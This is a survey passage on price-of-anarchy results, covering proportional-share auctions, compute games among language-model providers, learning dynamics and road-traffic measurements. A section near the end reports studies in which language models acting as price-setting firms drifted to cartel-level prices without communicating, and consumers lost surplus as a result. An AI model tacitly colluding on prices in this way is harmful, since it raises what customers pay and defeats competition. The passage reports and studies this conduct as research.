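The ranking of rules can also depend on the objective. Sanghavi and Hajek designed a rule to have the lowest possible price of anarchy when bidders pay what they bid and have no budget limits. According to *The efficiency of resource allocation mechanisms for budget-constrained users* (2017), this rule compares very differently with proportional sharing when bidders have budgets and the objective counts each bidder's value only up to their budget.

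### Rules that lose less

Johari proved that proportional sharing has the smallest worst-case loss among mechanisms that set a single price and meet certain mathematical conditions. Rules that drop one of these requirements can have a smaller worst-case loss.

Maheswaran and Basar keep the proportional shares but change the payments. In one version of their rule, a bidder that bids w when the others bid a total of B pays B × ln(1 + w/B) instead of w. If the bidder's share is x, an extra dollar in its bid then adds only 1 − x dollars to its payment. This cancels the factor of 1 − x in the equilibrium condition, so every equilibrium is efficient. But bidders pay different prices per unit, which a regulator might not accept. A bidder that gets half of the resource pays 31% less per unit than a very small one.

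*A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms* (Caragiannis, Fotakis and Skoulakis, 2026) describes rules that charge every provider the same price per unit but change how the bids determine the shares. The seller chooses a number α between 0 and 1 and divides the resource in proportion to the bids raised to the power 1/α. The price per unit is the sum of those powers, raised to the power α. If α is 1, the rule is ordinary proportional sharing. If α is 1/2 and two providers bid 3 and 4, their shares are 9/25 and 16/25 and the price is √(9 + 16) = 5, so they pay 1.80 and 3.20.

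The equilibrium condition becomes

v′(x) × (1 − x)/(1 − (1 − α)x) = price.

When α is small, the fraction in the middle is close to 1 unless x is close to 1, so even a large bidder bids almost as if it were a price taker. Cutting its bid would save money, but it would lose much more of the resource than under proportional sharing. An equilibrium always exists, and it is unique if values are smooth and rising. It achieves at least

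(1 + 2√α)/(1 + √α)²

of the best surplus, and no higher guarantee is possible for that α.

| α | Guaranteed fraction of best surplus | Share of a provider that bids 10% more than a rival, relative to the rival's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 1.10 times |
| 1/2 | 82.8% | 1.21 times |
| 1/4 | 88.9% | 1.46 times |
| 1/10 | 94.2% | 2.59 times |

The proof follows the same steps as before. In the worst case for α = 1/4, a large bidder gets 2/3 of the resource and the price is 2/3, so the surplus is 2/3 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 8/9. The seller also earns more. If each bidder's value is linear in its share, the seller's revenue is at least 1/(1 + α) of what it would earn from an auction that charges each bidder the loss it causes the others.

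This improvement makes small differences between bids matter a great deal, as the last column of the table shows. In the limit the highest bidder takes everything, and Caragiannis and colleagues give an example in which that auction achieves only 2/n of the best surplus with n bidders. Each bidder gains 1 from a share of 1/n and nothing more from a larger share. Two of them bid 1, split the resource and leave the others with nothing. This is an equilibrium only if each winner pays its whole bid. If winners paid in proportion to their shares, as they do when α is positive, a third bidder would gain by also bidding 1.

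Caragiannis and colleagues also simulated bidders that adjust their bids with a standard learning algorithm. In one test, a single bidder had a value between 0.9 and 1 per unit, and nine others had values below 0.1. The average surplus was 0.50 under proportional sharing and 0.92 with α = 1/10. This gap overstates the new rule's advantage at equilibrium, because the equilibrium surplus under proportional sharing is about 0.88 in a typical draw of these values. The simulated bidders were far from that equilibrium, probably because they could bid only in steps of 0.01, and the low-value bidders' equilibrium bids are smaller than that. When all the bidders drew their values from the same range, the choice of α made almost no difference.

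### Wireless operators and edge servers

*Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games* (Ben Mazziane, Mboulou Moutoubi and colleagues, 2026) applies proportional sharing to wireless networks. The bidders are service providers that have no network of their own and buy bandwidth from the company that owns one. Each provider values a share x of the bandwidth at N × ln(x), where N is its number of customers, because it wants to balance total speed and fairness among them. The paper proves that the equilibrium is unique by checking Rosen's condition, which in this game requires only checking the sign of a single function.

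Suppose one provider has nine customers, the other has one, and neither faces a binding budget or minimum bid. The optimum gives each customer a tenth of the bandwidth, so the large provider gets 90%. In equilibrium the price is 3 and the large provider gets 75%, so the small provider's customer has three times as much bandwidth as each of the others. The bound of 3/4 does not apply here because it requires values that are never negative, and the logarithm of a small share is negative. The total value in equilibrium is 0.72 below the optimum, in the units in which the providers value bandwidth. This loss is about the same as cutting every customer's speed by 7% from the optimum.

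*The Fixed-Server Locality Gap of Count–Load Assignment Games* (Li and Ma, 2026) studies a shared computing system without bids, in which each client either sends its whole job to one of a few edge servers (computers close to the users) or runs it itself. Each client's cost is the amount its choice adds to the total cost. The total cost is then a potential function, so the optimum is an equilibrium and the price of stability is 1. With M servers, however, the price of anarchy grows in proportion to κ raised to the power 1 − 1/2ᴹ, where κ is the ratio of the largest workload to the smallest. With two servers the power is 3/4, so multiplying κ by 16 multiplies the price of anarchy by about 8.

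## Language-model providers that choose how much computation to use

Companies that sell access to language models decide how much computation to spend on each answer. A model often does better if it first writes out a long chain of reasoning, or if it drafts several answers and keeps the best. Researchers call this extra computation test-time compute because it happens when the model is in use, not during training. Users usually pay per token, a word or fragment of a word that the model reads or writes. OpenAI bills its models' reasoning tokens as output, although users cannot read them. A provider that spends more computation on an answer can therefore charge more for it, whether or not the answer improves.

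Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Games*, model the choice of how much computation to use as a game between providers. Each provider charges a fixed price per token, set a fixed percentage above its cost, and its strategy is the amount of computation it uses per answer. Using more computation increases both the user's bill and the provider's profit on each answer. Users judge a provider by the value it offers, defined as the worth of its answers' quality minus the bill. Social surplus is the worth of the quality minus the cost of the computation.

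### A provider that wins in either mode

In the paper's introductory example, two providers each have a low and a high mode. A percentage point of accuracy is worth $0.02 to the user, and prices are 25% above cost. Amounts in the table are in dollars.

| Provider and mode | Accuracy | Cost | Bill | Value to the user | Profit if chosen | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider 1, low | 70% | 0.25 | 0.31 | 1.09 | 0.06 | 1.15 |
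| Provider 1, high | 90% | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Provider 2, low | 50% | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Provider 2, high | 95% | 10.00 | 12.50 | −10.60 | 2.50 | −8.10 |

Provider 2 can never offer more than 0.38, so users choose provider 1 in either mode. Provider 1 earns four times as much in the high mode and therefore uses it. The extra 20 points of accuracy are worth 0.40 to the user but cost 0.75 to produce. The surplus is 0.80 when it could have been 1.15, so the market achieves about 70% of the optimum. (Artola Velasco and colleagues use the inverted ratio, 1.15/0.80, or about 1.44.)

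A stronger rival would remove this loss. If provider 2's low mode cost 0.30 instead of 0.50, that mode would offer users 0.625, more than provider 1's high mode does. Provider 1 would have to use its low mode to keep its customers, and the surplus would be 1.15.

### Every pure equilibrium has the same surplus

Artola Velasco and colleagues describe the pure equilibria for users who always pick the best value, assuming no two offers tie. The provider that can offer the highest value serves everybody. It uses as much computation as it can while still giving users more value than any rival could offer. If using even more would be profitable, at least one rival must be making an offer good enough to deter the provider from doing so, even though that rival has no customers.

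The winner and its level of computation are thus the same in every pure equilibrium. Surplus depends only on these two things, so all pure equilibria have the same surplus and the price of anarchy equals the price of stability. In the original example, both are 70%.

A pure equilibrium always exists because the game is finite and every improving move raises a potential function. This function is a large constant times the second-highest value on offer, plus the logarithm of the winner's profit. The winner can gain only by using more computation while still winning, which raises its profit and leaves the second-highest value unchanged. A rival can gain only by offering more value than the winner. The old winner's offer then becomes the second-highest, and the constant is large enough that the increase in the second-highest value outweighs any fall in the winner's profit.

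In the variant with the stronger rival, if provider 1 starts in its low mode and provider 2 in its high mode, provider 1 switches to high and quadruples its profit. Provider 2 switches to low and takes all the users. Provider 1 returns to low and wins them back. Neither can then gain by switching again.

### Users who sometimes pick a worse offer

Users do not always find the best offer. Artola Velasco and colleagues allow for this by making each provider's market share proportional to exp(βV), where V is the value it offers and β measures how carefully users choose. Their main setting is β = 1,000 per dollar, which they base on laboratory studies of human choice. At that setting, an offer worth a tenth of a cent more attracts about 2.7 times as many users.

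A pure equilibrium still exists, but every provider now has some customers, and there is no simple formula for what each one chooses. If β is high enough, any pure equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the game with perfect choice. At lower values of β, different equilibria might have different surpluses.

### Simulated markets

To measure the loss, Artola Velasco and colleagues simulated markets in which each provider served one open-weight model. Nine providers served ordinary models from the Llama and Qwen families, and in a separate market three served reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1. All the models have at most 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The ordinary models generated up to 64 answers to each question, and the provider returned either the most common answer or the one that a separate scoring model rated highest. The questions came from four public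 tests: GSM8K (school mathematics), AIME (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).

Artola Velasco and colleagues took token prices from a public list of providers and calculated costs by assuming a margin of 25%. They also assumed values for accuracy: 0.8 cents for GSM8K and TruthfulQA, 2 cents for GPQA and 5 cents for AIME. They describe these amounts as the value of one percentage point, but their results fit only if the amounts are the value of a fully correct answer, which is a hundred times less per point. For example, the best GSM8K provider creates a surplus of about 0.74 cents per question, but at 0.8 cents per point, its accuracy of over 90% would be worth more than 72 cents.

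All providers started at the lowest level of computation and took turns adjusting it until none could gain by changing it further. On GSM8K, with the scoring model choosing among the drafts, the nine-provider market settled after 44 steps. The best choice of computation levels would have produced 1.19 times the equilibrium surplus, so the market lost 16% of the achievable surplus. The three reasoning models settled after 12 steps and lost about 0.6%. These figures describe only the equilibria that the simulation reached, so the true price of anarchy could be worse if a market has other equilibria.

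The margin hardly affects these results. Prices are fixed in the simulation, so a smaller margin reduces the profit from every level of computation in the same proportion and leaves each provider's best choice unchanged. At margins of 5% and 15%, the nine providers end up with the same bills and quality as at 25%.

### An auction for each task

Artola Velasco and colleagues propose replacing posted token prices with an auction. A user submits sample questions to a platform, and each provider bids a quality and a price. The provider whose bid has the highest value, meaning the worth of its quality minus its price, wins the task. The user pays the winner the worth of its quality minus the value of the second-best bid.

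In the two-provider example, provider 1 bids its low mode at cost, an offer worth 1.40 − 0.25 = 1.15. Provider 2's best offer is worth 0.50. Provider 1 wins, receives 1.40 − 0.50 = 0.90 and earns 0.65. If it used the high mode, it would receive 1.80 − 0.50 = 1.30 and earn 0.30 after its cost of 1.00. The winner's profit is the surplus it creates minus the value of the rival's bid. It cannot influence that bid, so it chooses the amount of computation that maximizes surplus. Its own price affects only whether it wins, and bidding its cost makes it win exactly when winning is profitable. The provider that can create the most surplus therefore wins, and the ratio is 1.

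This holds for the equilibrium in which everyone bids truthfully. *Test-Time Compute Games* also covers a version in which providers may report any quality and the platform pays according to the quality it measures afterwards. Suppose provider 2 reports a quality worth 1.20 at a price of zero, while provider 1 asks 1.40 for its low mode, which leaves the user no net benefit. Provider 2 wins, receives 1.00 for answers worth 1.00, and earns 0.50. Provider 1 could win only by beating 1.20, and would then receive 0.20, less than its cost. Neither provider can gain by changing only its own bid, so this is a Nash equilibrium, with 43% of the best possible surplus.

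The same problem affects second-price auctions in general. According to *Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient* (2012), even a single-item auction has no efficiency guarantee if bidders may bid any amount. *Bounding the inefficiency of outcomes in generalized second price auctions* (2012) excludes such equilibria on the grounds that bidders will avoid overbidding, which can never help them and may cost them money. Provider 2 would lose money if provider 1 bid between 0.50 and 1.20. If those equilibria are included, the auction's price of stability is 1 but its price of anarchy is not.

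### Why the auction gains more than 19%

In the nine-provider GSM8K market, the auction raises surplus by about 25%, more than the 19% that the planner behind the ratio of 1.19 could achieve. That planner can change how much computation each provider uses but has to accept the token prices and the users' imperfect choices, so some users still pick a poor provider, whereas the auction sends every user to the best one.

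The equilibrium surplus is 5.8 thousandths of a dollar per question, and that planner could reach about 6.9. If all users went to the best provider, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and it still drafted 16 answers to each question as it does in equilibrium, the surplus would be 6.43. In the auction it drafts only two, and the surplus is 7.36. About 0.6 of the auction's gain over the equilibrium comes from better matching, and about 0.9 comes from saving the cost of fourteen drafts that add almost nothing to accuracy.

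The gain depends heavily on how carefully users choose and on how much they value a correct answer. The table covers the same nine models and lists surplus in thousandths of a dollar per question.

| Value of a correct answer | β | Surplus in the market | Surplus in the auction | Market as a fraction of auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 cents | 200 | 4.73 | 7.36 | 64% |
| 0.8 cents | 1,000 | 5.83 | 7.36 | 79% |
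| 0.8 cents | 100,000 | 7.24 | 7.36 | 98% |
| 0.4 cents | 1,000 | 2.25 | 3.63 | 62% |
| 1.6 cents | 1,000 | 13.41 | 14.86 | 90% |

When users choose almost perfectly, competition causes little efficiency loss in this market. The loss also shrinks as answers become more valuable, because the wasted computation becomes a smaller part of the total and users notice differences between providers more. A user who would pay a dollar for a correct answer would therefore probably lose a much smaller fraction than these simulated users do.

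Providers and users may divide the gain unevenly. In the nine-provider market, the average bill falls by almost three quarters, users gain 29% and providers' profit falls by 28%. With the three reasoning models, profit triples and users gain 2.8%. Users can also lose from the auction. In the two-provider example they get 0.50 from it, compared with 0.55 from the market, because provider 1 keeps almost all of its advantage over a weak rival.

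*Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) finds the same pattern in a platform that auctions questions one at a time. The platform learns each provider's quality by grading its answers, and the providers learn their own costs as they go. Users may pay less than under fixed token prices if qualified providers have similar costs, and more if one provider has far lower costs than the rest.

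### How far the model fits real markets

Artola Velasco and colleagues assume that cost rises in proportion to the number of tokens, and this assumption probably matters most. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Who Pays for Thinking?*, measured bills and costs on programming tasks. When the hardware handled one task at a time, going from one draft to eight multiplied the bill by about 8 but the cost by only 1.3 to 2.0. A provider's margin then grows with computation, so its incentive to use more is stronger than in Artola Velasco and colleagues' model, but the extra computation also wastes less. If cost rose that slowly in the GSM8K market, the fourteen extra drafts would waste about 0.1 thousandths of a dollar instead of 0.9. A provider that already fills its hardware with other users' requests would probably save less.

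Feng and Stiller find that charging by the token can produce a higher surplus than charging a fixed price per request, which gives a provider little reason to do more than the minimum. For one model, eight drafts produced 19 more correct answers and 8 more wrong ones than a single draft over 106 tasks. They calculate that the extra drafts are worthwhile if a correct answer is worth more than the sum of about $0.10, 0.42 times the harm from a wrong answer, and about three times the cost of an hour's waiting. Above that threshold, token pricing gives the higher surplus, provided users buy the service under both schemes.

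Users also have some control over computation, which the game leaves out. OpenAI lets customers set a model's reasoning effort and limit the number of tokens it generates. Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu (2026), in *Keep, Customize, or Exit*, study a single provider that sets a token price and a default amount of reasoning. In their model, the default affects the amount of reasoning only if users value the convenience of keeping it. In the two-provider example, a user who could choose the mode would pick provider 1's low mode, which is also the social optimum.

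The simulated users are identical and respond strongly to value. *State of AI* (2026) studied usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models. It found that the market is strongly segmented and that a 10% lower price is associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage. The price comparison is across models of different quality, so it does not isolate the effect of a price cut. If users do respond this weakly, rivals will do less to limit how much computation a provider uses.

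The ratios 1.44 and 1.19 are for single instances, and no guarantee holds for the whole class of these games. Suppose provider 1's low mode offers users a value of 1.01 and creates a surplus of 1.03, while its high mode offers a value of 0.50. Provider 2's answers are worth 126, cost 100 and sell for 125, so they offer a value of 1 and create a surplus of 26. Users who pick the best value all choose provider 1's low mode. A planner could raise the surplus from 1.03 to 26 by making provider 1 use its high mode, since everyone would then switch to provider 2. Raising the worth and price of provider 2's answers by the right amounts brings the fraction of the best possible surplus that is achieved as close to zero as one likes. The loss occurs because users ignore the provider's profit when they choose, not because provider 1 uses too much computation.

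## Whether competitors reach these equilibria

Both ratios describe equilibria, so they apply to a real market only if its players reach one. Roughgarden lists reasons they might not. Players may fail to coordinate on one of several equilibria, a pure equilibrium may not exist, and finding one may take too much computation. He therefore also considers players who learn from experience.

### Learning without regret

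Suppose the same game takes place every day. A player's regret is its average cost so far minus the average cost it would have had by using the best single strategy every day against the same moves by the others. A no-regret algorithm drives this difference to zero or below over time, whatever the others do. Multiplicative weights, a standard example, keeps a weight for each strategy, reduces the weights of costlier strategies more, and picks strategies with probabilities proportional to their weights. With suitable step sizes, total regret over T days grows no faster than √T, so the bound on average regret shrinks to zero.

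If every player learns this way, the observed frequencies of strategy profiles approach a coarse correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over profiles in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed strategy. Every Nash equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium, but play that never settles down can also produce one.

Roughgarden gives an example with four players and six machines, where a player's cost is the number of players on its machine. In a pure equilibrium, the players use separate machines and each has a cost of 1. Now suppose that in each round they use either only the odd-numbered machines or only the even-numbered ones, with two players sharing a machine and the other two alone. If all such outcomes are equally likely, each player shares half the time, so its average cost is 3/2. Always using the same machine would also give an average cost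 of 3/2, because each of the other three players is on it a sixth of the time. The players could therefore cycle through these outcomes forever with no regret. A player who knew its assignment in advance could do better by switching to the other group of machines, which would all be empty.

### Why the efficiency bounds still hold

The earlier claim that smoothness bounds also cover players who learn has a short proof. Let sᵗ be the profile in round t, s* the optimum, and rᵢ player i's average regret (or zero, if its regret is negative). By the definition of regret, player i's average cost is at most rᵢ more than it would have been if the player had used its part of s* in every round. Add this up over all players and apply the smoothness inequality in each round:

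average C(sᵗ) ≤ λC(s*) + μ × average C(sᵗ) + Σ rᵢ.

Moving the μ term to the left gives

average C(sᵗ) ≤ (λC(s*) + Σ rᵢ)/(1 − μ).

For congestion games with affine delays, the average total cost over time is at most 5/2 times the optimal cost plus 3/2 times the players' combined regret, whatever algorithms they use. As regret vanishes, the bound approaches the earlier one of 5/2 times the optimal cost, even if the players never reach a Nash equilibrium. The cost in a single round can exceed the bound.

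Nadav and Roughgarden show in *The Limits of Smoothness* that smoothness bounds cover a strictly larger set of outcomes than the coarse correlated equilibria, so a bound tailored to those equilibria can be tighter. When a smoothness argument proves that equilibria are fully efficient, a family of no-regret algorithms can approach Nash equilibria themselves, according to *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria* (2023).

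### An equilibrium that beats the benchmark

Learning can also produce outcomes better than the benchmark treated as optimal. *Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) studies a platform that divides a fixed budget among content creators. Each creator has a private cost and decides whether to take part. The platform pays each participant in proportion to the value that would be lost without them. The benchmark is the most valuable group of creators whose total cost fits within the budget.

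Suppose the budget is 1 and there are two creators, each adding a value of 1 at a cost of 0.6. A creator who takes part alone receives 1, and if both take part, they receive 0.5 each. Their joint cost of 1.2 exceeds the budget, so the benchmark is one creator and a value of 1. In any pure equilibrium exactly one takes part, since a second would receive 0.5 for work that costs 0.6.

Now suppose both creators take part with probability 2/3, and each takes part alone with probability 1/6. A creator gains 0.4 when alone and loses 0.1 when both take part, which averages to zero. Always staying out would also earn zero, and always taking part would only add rounds that lose 0.1, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Its expected value is 5/3, so the price of stability over coarse correlated equilibria is at least 5/3, whereas in the surplus form it is normally at most 1.

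The comparison slightly favors the equilibrium, because a planner has to respect the budget in every outcome, whereas creators who can always stay out need only cover their costs on average. Here the average total cost is 0.6 × 5/3 = 1, exactly the budget. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that when creators' values add up, the equilibrium value is at most twice the benchmark. In this example, the ratio gets arbitrarily close to two as the costs fall toward 0.5.

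The worst case falls short of the benchmark. Every coarse correlated equilibrium still achieves at least (1 − 2λ)/2 of the benchmark if no creator's cost exceeds a fraction λ of the budget, with λ below 1/2. That is 40% when λ is 0.1. Anagnostides and colleagues prove this without a smoothness argument. They have practical reasons to look beyond pure equilibria, because finding one is computationally hard in their game, and none may exist under another natural payment rule, based on the Shapley value.

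### Worst cases that players leave

The 5/2 bound is exact, but an equilibrium that attains it can be easy to disturb. In the earlier example, all four players take detours, though each would do equally well on its direct link. If the first player switches to its direct link and the others then respond one at a time, each of them gains by switching too, and all four end up on their direct links.

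| Player that moves to its direct link | Its delay before and after | Potential | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | – | 8 | 10 |
| u to v | 3 → 3 | 8 | 11 |
| u to w | 4 → 2 | 6 | 8 |
| v to w | 2 → 1 | 5 | 6 |
| w to v | 2 → 1 | 4 | 4 |

One costless move takes the players to the optimum, and so does experimentation. If each player tries its direct link with a small probability q, the direct link becomes cheaper on average for all four, by 3q for the first two players in the table and by q for the others.

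Piliouras and colleagues prove that, in the standard examples behind the 5/2 bound, the starting points from which smooth learning rules reach the bad equilibrium have probability zero. To make the smoothness inequalities exact, those examples must leave players indifferent, which places the bad equilibrium at a saddle of the potential function. In one three-player example, the bad equilibrium is at the potential's highest point, while learning lowers the potential.

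A small change to the delays can make the bad equilibrium strictly stable while keeping the ratio close to 5/2, but then only a tiny region of starting points leads to it. Other bad equilibria can be reached from a larger region. In the standards game, two providers who each start by choosing A with a probability below 1/11 will settle on B, because B gives them a higher payoff.

This suggests averaging over equilibria, weighting each by the share of starting points that lead to it. Piliouras and colleagues do this for their two-player game with four resources, whose price of anarchy can be any number w above 1. The average cost is at most twice the optimum, however large w is. But like the price of anarchy, this average is sensitive to constants added to the costs, and a suitable shift makes it unbounded relative to the optimum.

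### No regret and poor choices

Players with no regret can still play obviously badly. Suppose two players use two machines, and each player's cost is the number of players on its machine. Each machine has a slow entrance that adds 0.2 to the cost and has no advantage. The players alternate between the machines so that they never share one, but they always use the slow entrance, so each has a cost of 1.2 per round. A player that always used the normal entrance to the same machine would share it half the time and have an average cost of 1.5, so neither player has regret. Yet either could reduce its cost by 0.2 in every round by using the normal entrance.

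Piliouras and colleagues prove that no-regret algorithms can converge quickly to this sort of outcome, even in games with smoothness guarantees. Their proof uses algorithms chosen adversarially to reach it, so the theorem shows what the no-regret condition allows, not what ordinary learners do. The efficiency bound still holds, and total cost in the example is 1.2 times the optimum.

A stricter test is whether a player has swap regret, meaning that it would have done better by replacing one strategy with another every time it used the first. This test would detect the slow entrance immediately, but passing it does not guarantee that play settles. Piliouras and colleagues construct a game with six players and two strategies each in which swap regret vanishes quickly while play is chaotic, meaning that it never repeats and that tiny differences at the start grow into entirely different paths.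 The chaos requires starting points that are exactly symmetric between two groups of three players. In their simulations, a slight asymmetry makes play cycle repeatedly.

### Players who overreact

Learners can overshoot the Wardrop equilibrium even in very large populations, where rising delays make it unique and it minimizes the potential. Piliouras and colleagues analyze two identical links, each with a delay of xᵖ when it carries a share x of the traffic. Splitting the users evenly is both the equilibrium and the optimum, so the price of anarchy is 1. Users learn by multiplicative weights with a fixed step. After each round, the odds of choosing the slower link fall by a factor of e^(aΔ), where a is a constant and Δ is the difference in delay.

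If a is below 2ᵖ⁺¹/p, traffic that starts close to an even split returns to it. Above that threshold, users crowd onto one link, find it slow, rush to the other, and repeat this indefinitely. The table, calculated from their model, shows what happens when a is 25% above the threshold.

| Power p | Threshold for a | Share crowding onto one link | Average cost ÷ optimum | Limit as a grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
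| 1 | 4 | 86% | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 86% | 2.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 99% | 15.4 | 16 |

In the limit, everyone is on the same link in every round and waits 1, while an even split would mean a wait of 1/2ᵖ, so the ratio is 2ᵖ. With fourth-power delays this is 16, whereas the average wait at a Wardrop equilibrium is at most 2.15 times the optimum. On identical links, play alternates between two states. Chaos appears on unequal links, as Piliouras and colleagues show for gradient descent, another common learning rule.

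These users have high regret, because in the limit they wait 1 per round, while staying on either link would have meant an average wait of 1/2. The no-regret theorem therefore does not apply to them, and smaller steps would return them to equilibrium. Piliouras and colleagues reply that users would have to match their steps to the largest possible delay in the network, which they cannot know. With steps that shrink in the standard way, the time to get near equilibrium grows at least in proportion to m²ᵖ for m routes with p-th-power delays. For fourth-power delays, going from two routes to four multiplies this lower bound by 256.

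Defenders of worst-case bounds treat them as guarantees, not forecasts. Roughgarden counts it as an advantage that a bound on every equilibrium "obviates the need to predict a single outcome". On this view, the instability of the 5/2 examples is good news, since players who adjust gradually will usually do better than the guarantee. The overreacting users are a more serious objection because their cost exceeds the bound, and a guarantee for players without regret is of little use if real players have a lot of it. Anyone with the cost functions and a record of past play can check this by calculating the players' regret.

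### Firms that expect a reaction

Regret is calculated with the other players' moves held fixed. A firm that competes with the same rivals every week knows that they will respond to its moves, which makes possible outcomes that neither ratio covers.

In the Cournot duopoly, each provider earns 1/8 per round if both offer 1/4, and 1/9 at the one-shot equilibrium. If one offers 1/4, the other can earn 9/64 that round by offering more. Both might therefore plan to offer 1/4 until somebody cheats and 1/3 forever afterwards. Cheating then gains 1/64 now and loses 1/8 − 1/9 = 1/72 in every later round. If a provider values next round's profit at a fraction δ of this round's, that loss is worth δ/(1 − δ) × 1/72 today. The plan is an equilibrium of the repeated game if δ is at least 9/17, or about 0.53. Surplus is then 75% of the maximum, below the 89% that both ratios give for the one-shot game.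 A no-regret learner would not keep to the plan, because its regret would grow by 1/64 every round.

Repeating the game can also help players sustain a better outcome. In Nash's example where both players lose 1, the threat of returning to that outcome can hold them at a gain of 1 each if the discount factor δ is at least 9/11. According to *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), the theory of repeated games shows which outcomes players can sustain but does not predict which one a given process will reach. Experiments are needed to find out which outcomes automated sellers reach.

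### Language models that set prices

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran markets in which four language models set prices for four competing firms. The models were the cheapest versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, with reasoning at its lowest setting. Each firm's product costs 1 to make. The one-shot equilibrium price is 1.33, and a cartel would charge 2.05. Lee told each model to maximize long-run profit and showed it the last 20 rounds of prices and its own sales and profits. The models could not communicate and did not know the demand function. Lee tested 11 combinations of models, with 20 runs of 200 rounds each.

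Over the last 50 rounds, 99 of the 220 runs had profits near the cartel level and another 39 were partway there. In 29 runs, prices went far above the cartel price, so the firms lost customers and profit. Only 46 runs ended near the one-shot equilibrium, and seven ended with prices below cost.

The loss of surplus depends on how high the price goes. Under Lee's demand function, the one-shot equilibrium achieves 99.8% of the maximum surplus and the cartel price achieves 86%. In four of the 20 markets with only Gemini firms, every firm stayed at its opening price of 3.00. That price achieves about 11% of the maximum surplus and leaves each firm with less than half its one-shot equilibrium profit.

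The choice of model mattered most. Markets with only Claude firms captured 79% of the extra profit available to a cartel, and markets with only DeepSeek firms captured 24%. In markets with only GPT firms, prices usually drifted above the cartel level and never settled. Mixing models had no consistent effect. Of the 20 markets with two Gemini and two Claude firms, 19 ended near the cartel level, compared with 3 of 20 markets with one firm of each kind. After Lee corrects for multiple comparisons, none of the differences between a mixed market and its single-model counterparts is statistically significant.

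These prices may not be equilibria of the repeated game. A firm that cut its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at the cartel price would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. After round 30, Gemini and Claude firms cut their own prices after only about a fifth of new undercuts. With so little retaliation, high prices may have lasted mainly because few firms undercut them. Lee also cites evidence from a real market, German petrol stations, where margins rose after both firms in a local duopoly had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.

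Bichler and colleagues find that how a firm uses a model matters as much as which model it uses. In their main market, two firms sell identical goods and the cheaper one gets every customer, so the one-shot equilibrium price is close to cost. When the models set a price every round and had the full history of both firms' prices, consumers kept 15% of the surplus. When the models received summaries of their own results and assigned probabilities to a range of prices every 25 rounds, consumers kept 95%. Total surplus is the same in both cases because everyone buys at any price up to the ceiling, so the surplus ratio is always 1 and does not reflect what consumers lose.

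In a second market, with differentiated products, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time. Hiding the rival's price or replacing the full history with a summary roughly halved the amount by which prices exceeded the one-shot equilibrium. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price made little difference. Hiding prices is not a reliable remedy, however, because in single runs that paired different setups, a model that could not see its rival's price still learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable.

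Ordinary learning algorithms were more competitive but slow to reach equilibrium. Bichler and colleagues paired seven of them in every combination, and 25 of the 28 markets ended near the one-shot equilibrium after ten million rounds. When neither algorithm used the rival's price, the median time to get there was about 600,000 rounds, which is over a year if a firm changes its price every minute.

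### Measured ratios on roads

Most field measurements of the price of anarchy come from road traffic. Theory suggests the ratio should depend heavily on how busy the roads are. In Pigou's example, it changes with the total number of users as follows.

| Total traffic | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of anarchy | 1.00 | 1.13 | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1.05 |

The worst case of 4/3 occurs at only one level of traffic. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games as a Function of the Demand* (2019) describes a similar pattern in studies of Boston, London and New York, where the ratio is 1 in light traffic, fluctuates in between, and returns to 1 in heavy traffic. This pattern is common but not universal. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) gives examples of networks of parallel links in which the ratio stays above 1 at every level of traffic.

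*How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (2017) uses the recorded commutes of students in Singapore, dividing the time their car trips took by the time Google's directions service gave for the best route. The result is 1.40 if the service assumes heavy traffic and 1.94 if it assumes light traffic, and the paper treats these as lower and upper limits on the true ratio. Both figures lie between the 4/3 bound for affine delays and the 2.15 bound for fourth-power delays. Recorded trips may include stops and wrong turns unrelated to selfish routing, which would make both figures too high. *When is selfish routing bad?* puts the upper estimate for Singapore much lower, between 1.11 and 1.22, so even for one city the measured loss depends heavily on the method.

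Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, estimate the ratio without a directions service. They use minute-by-minute average speeds on 13,000 road segments in eastern Massachusetts in 2012. From the speeds they infer how much traffic each road carried, and then look for the delay functions and travel demand that would make this traffic a Wardrop equilibrium. They use these to divide total delay under selfish routing by total delay under optimal routing. They also propose that navigation apps recommend the optimal routes. Because the method assumes that observed traffic is close to equilibrium, it can estimate how inefficient an equilibrium is but cannot test whether drivers have reached one.
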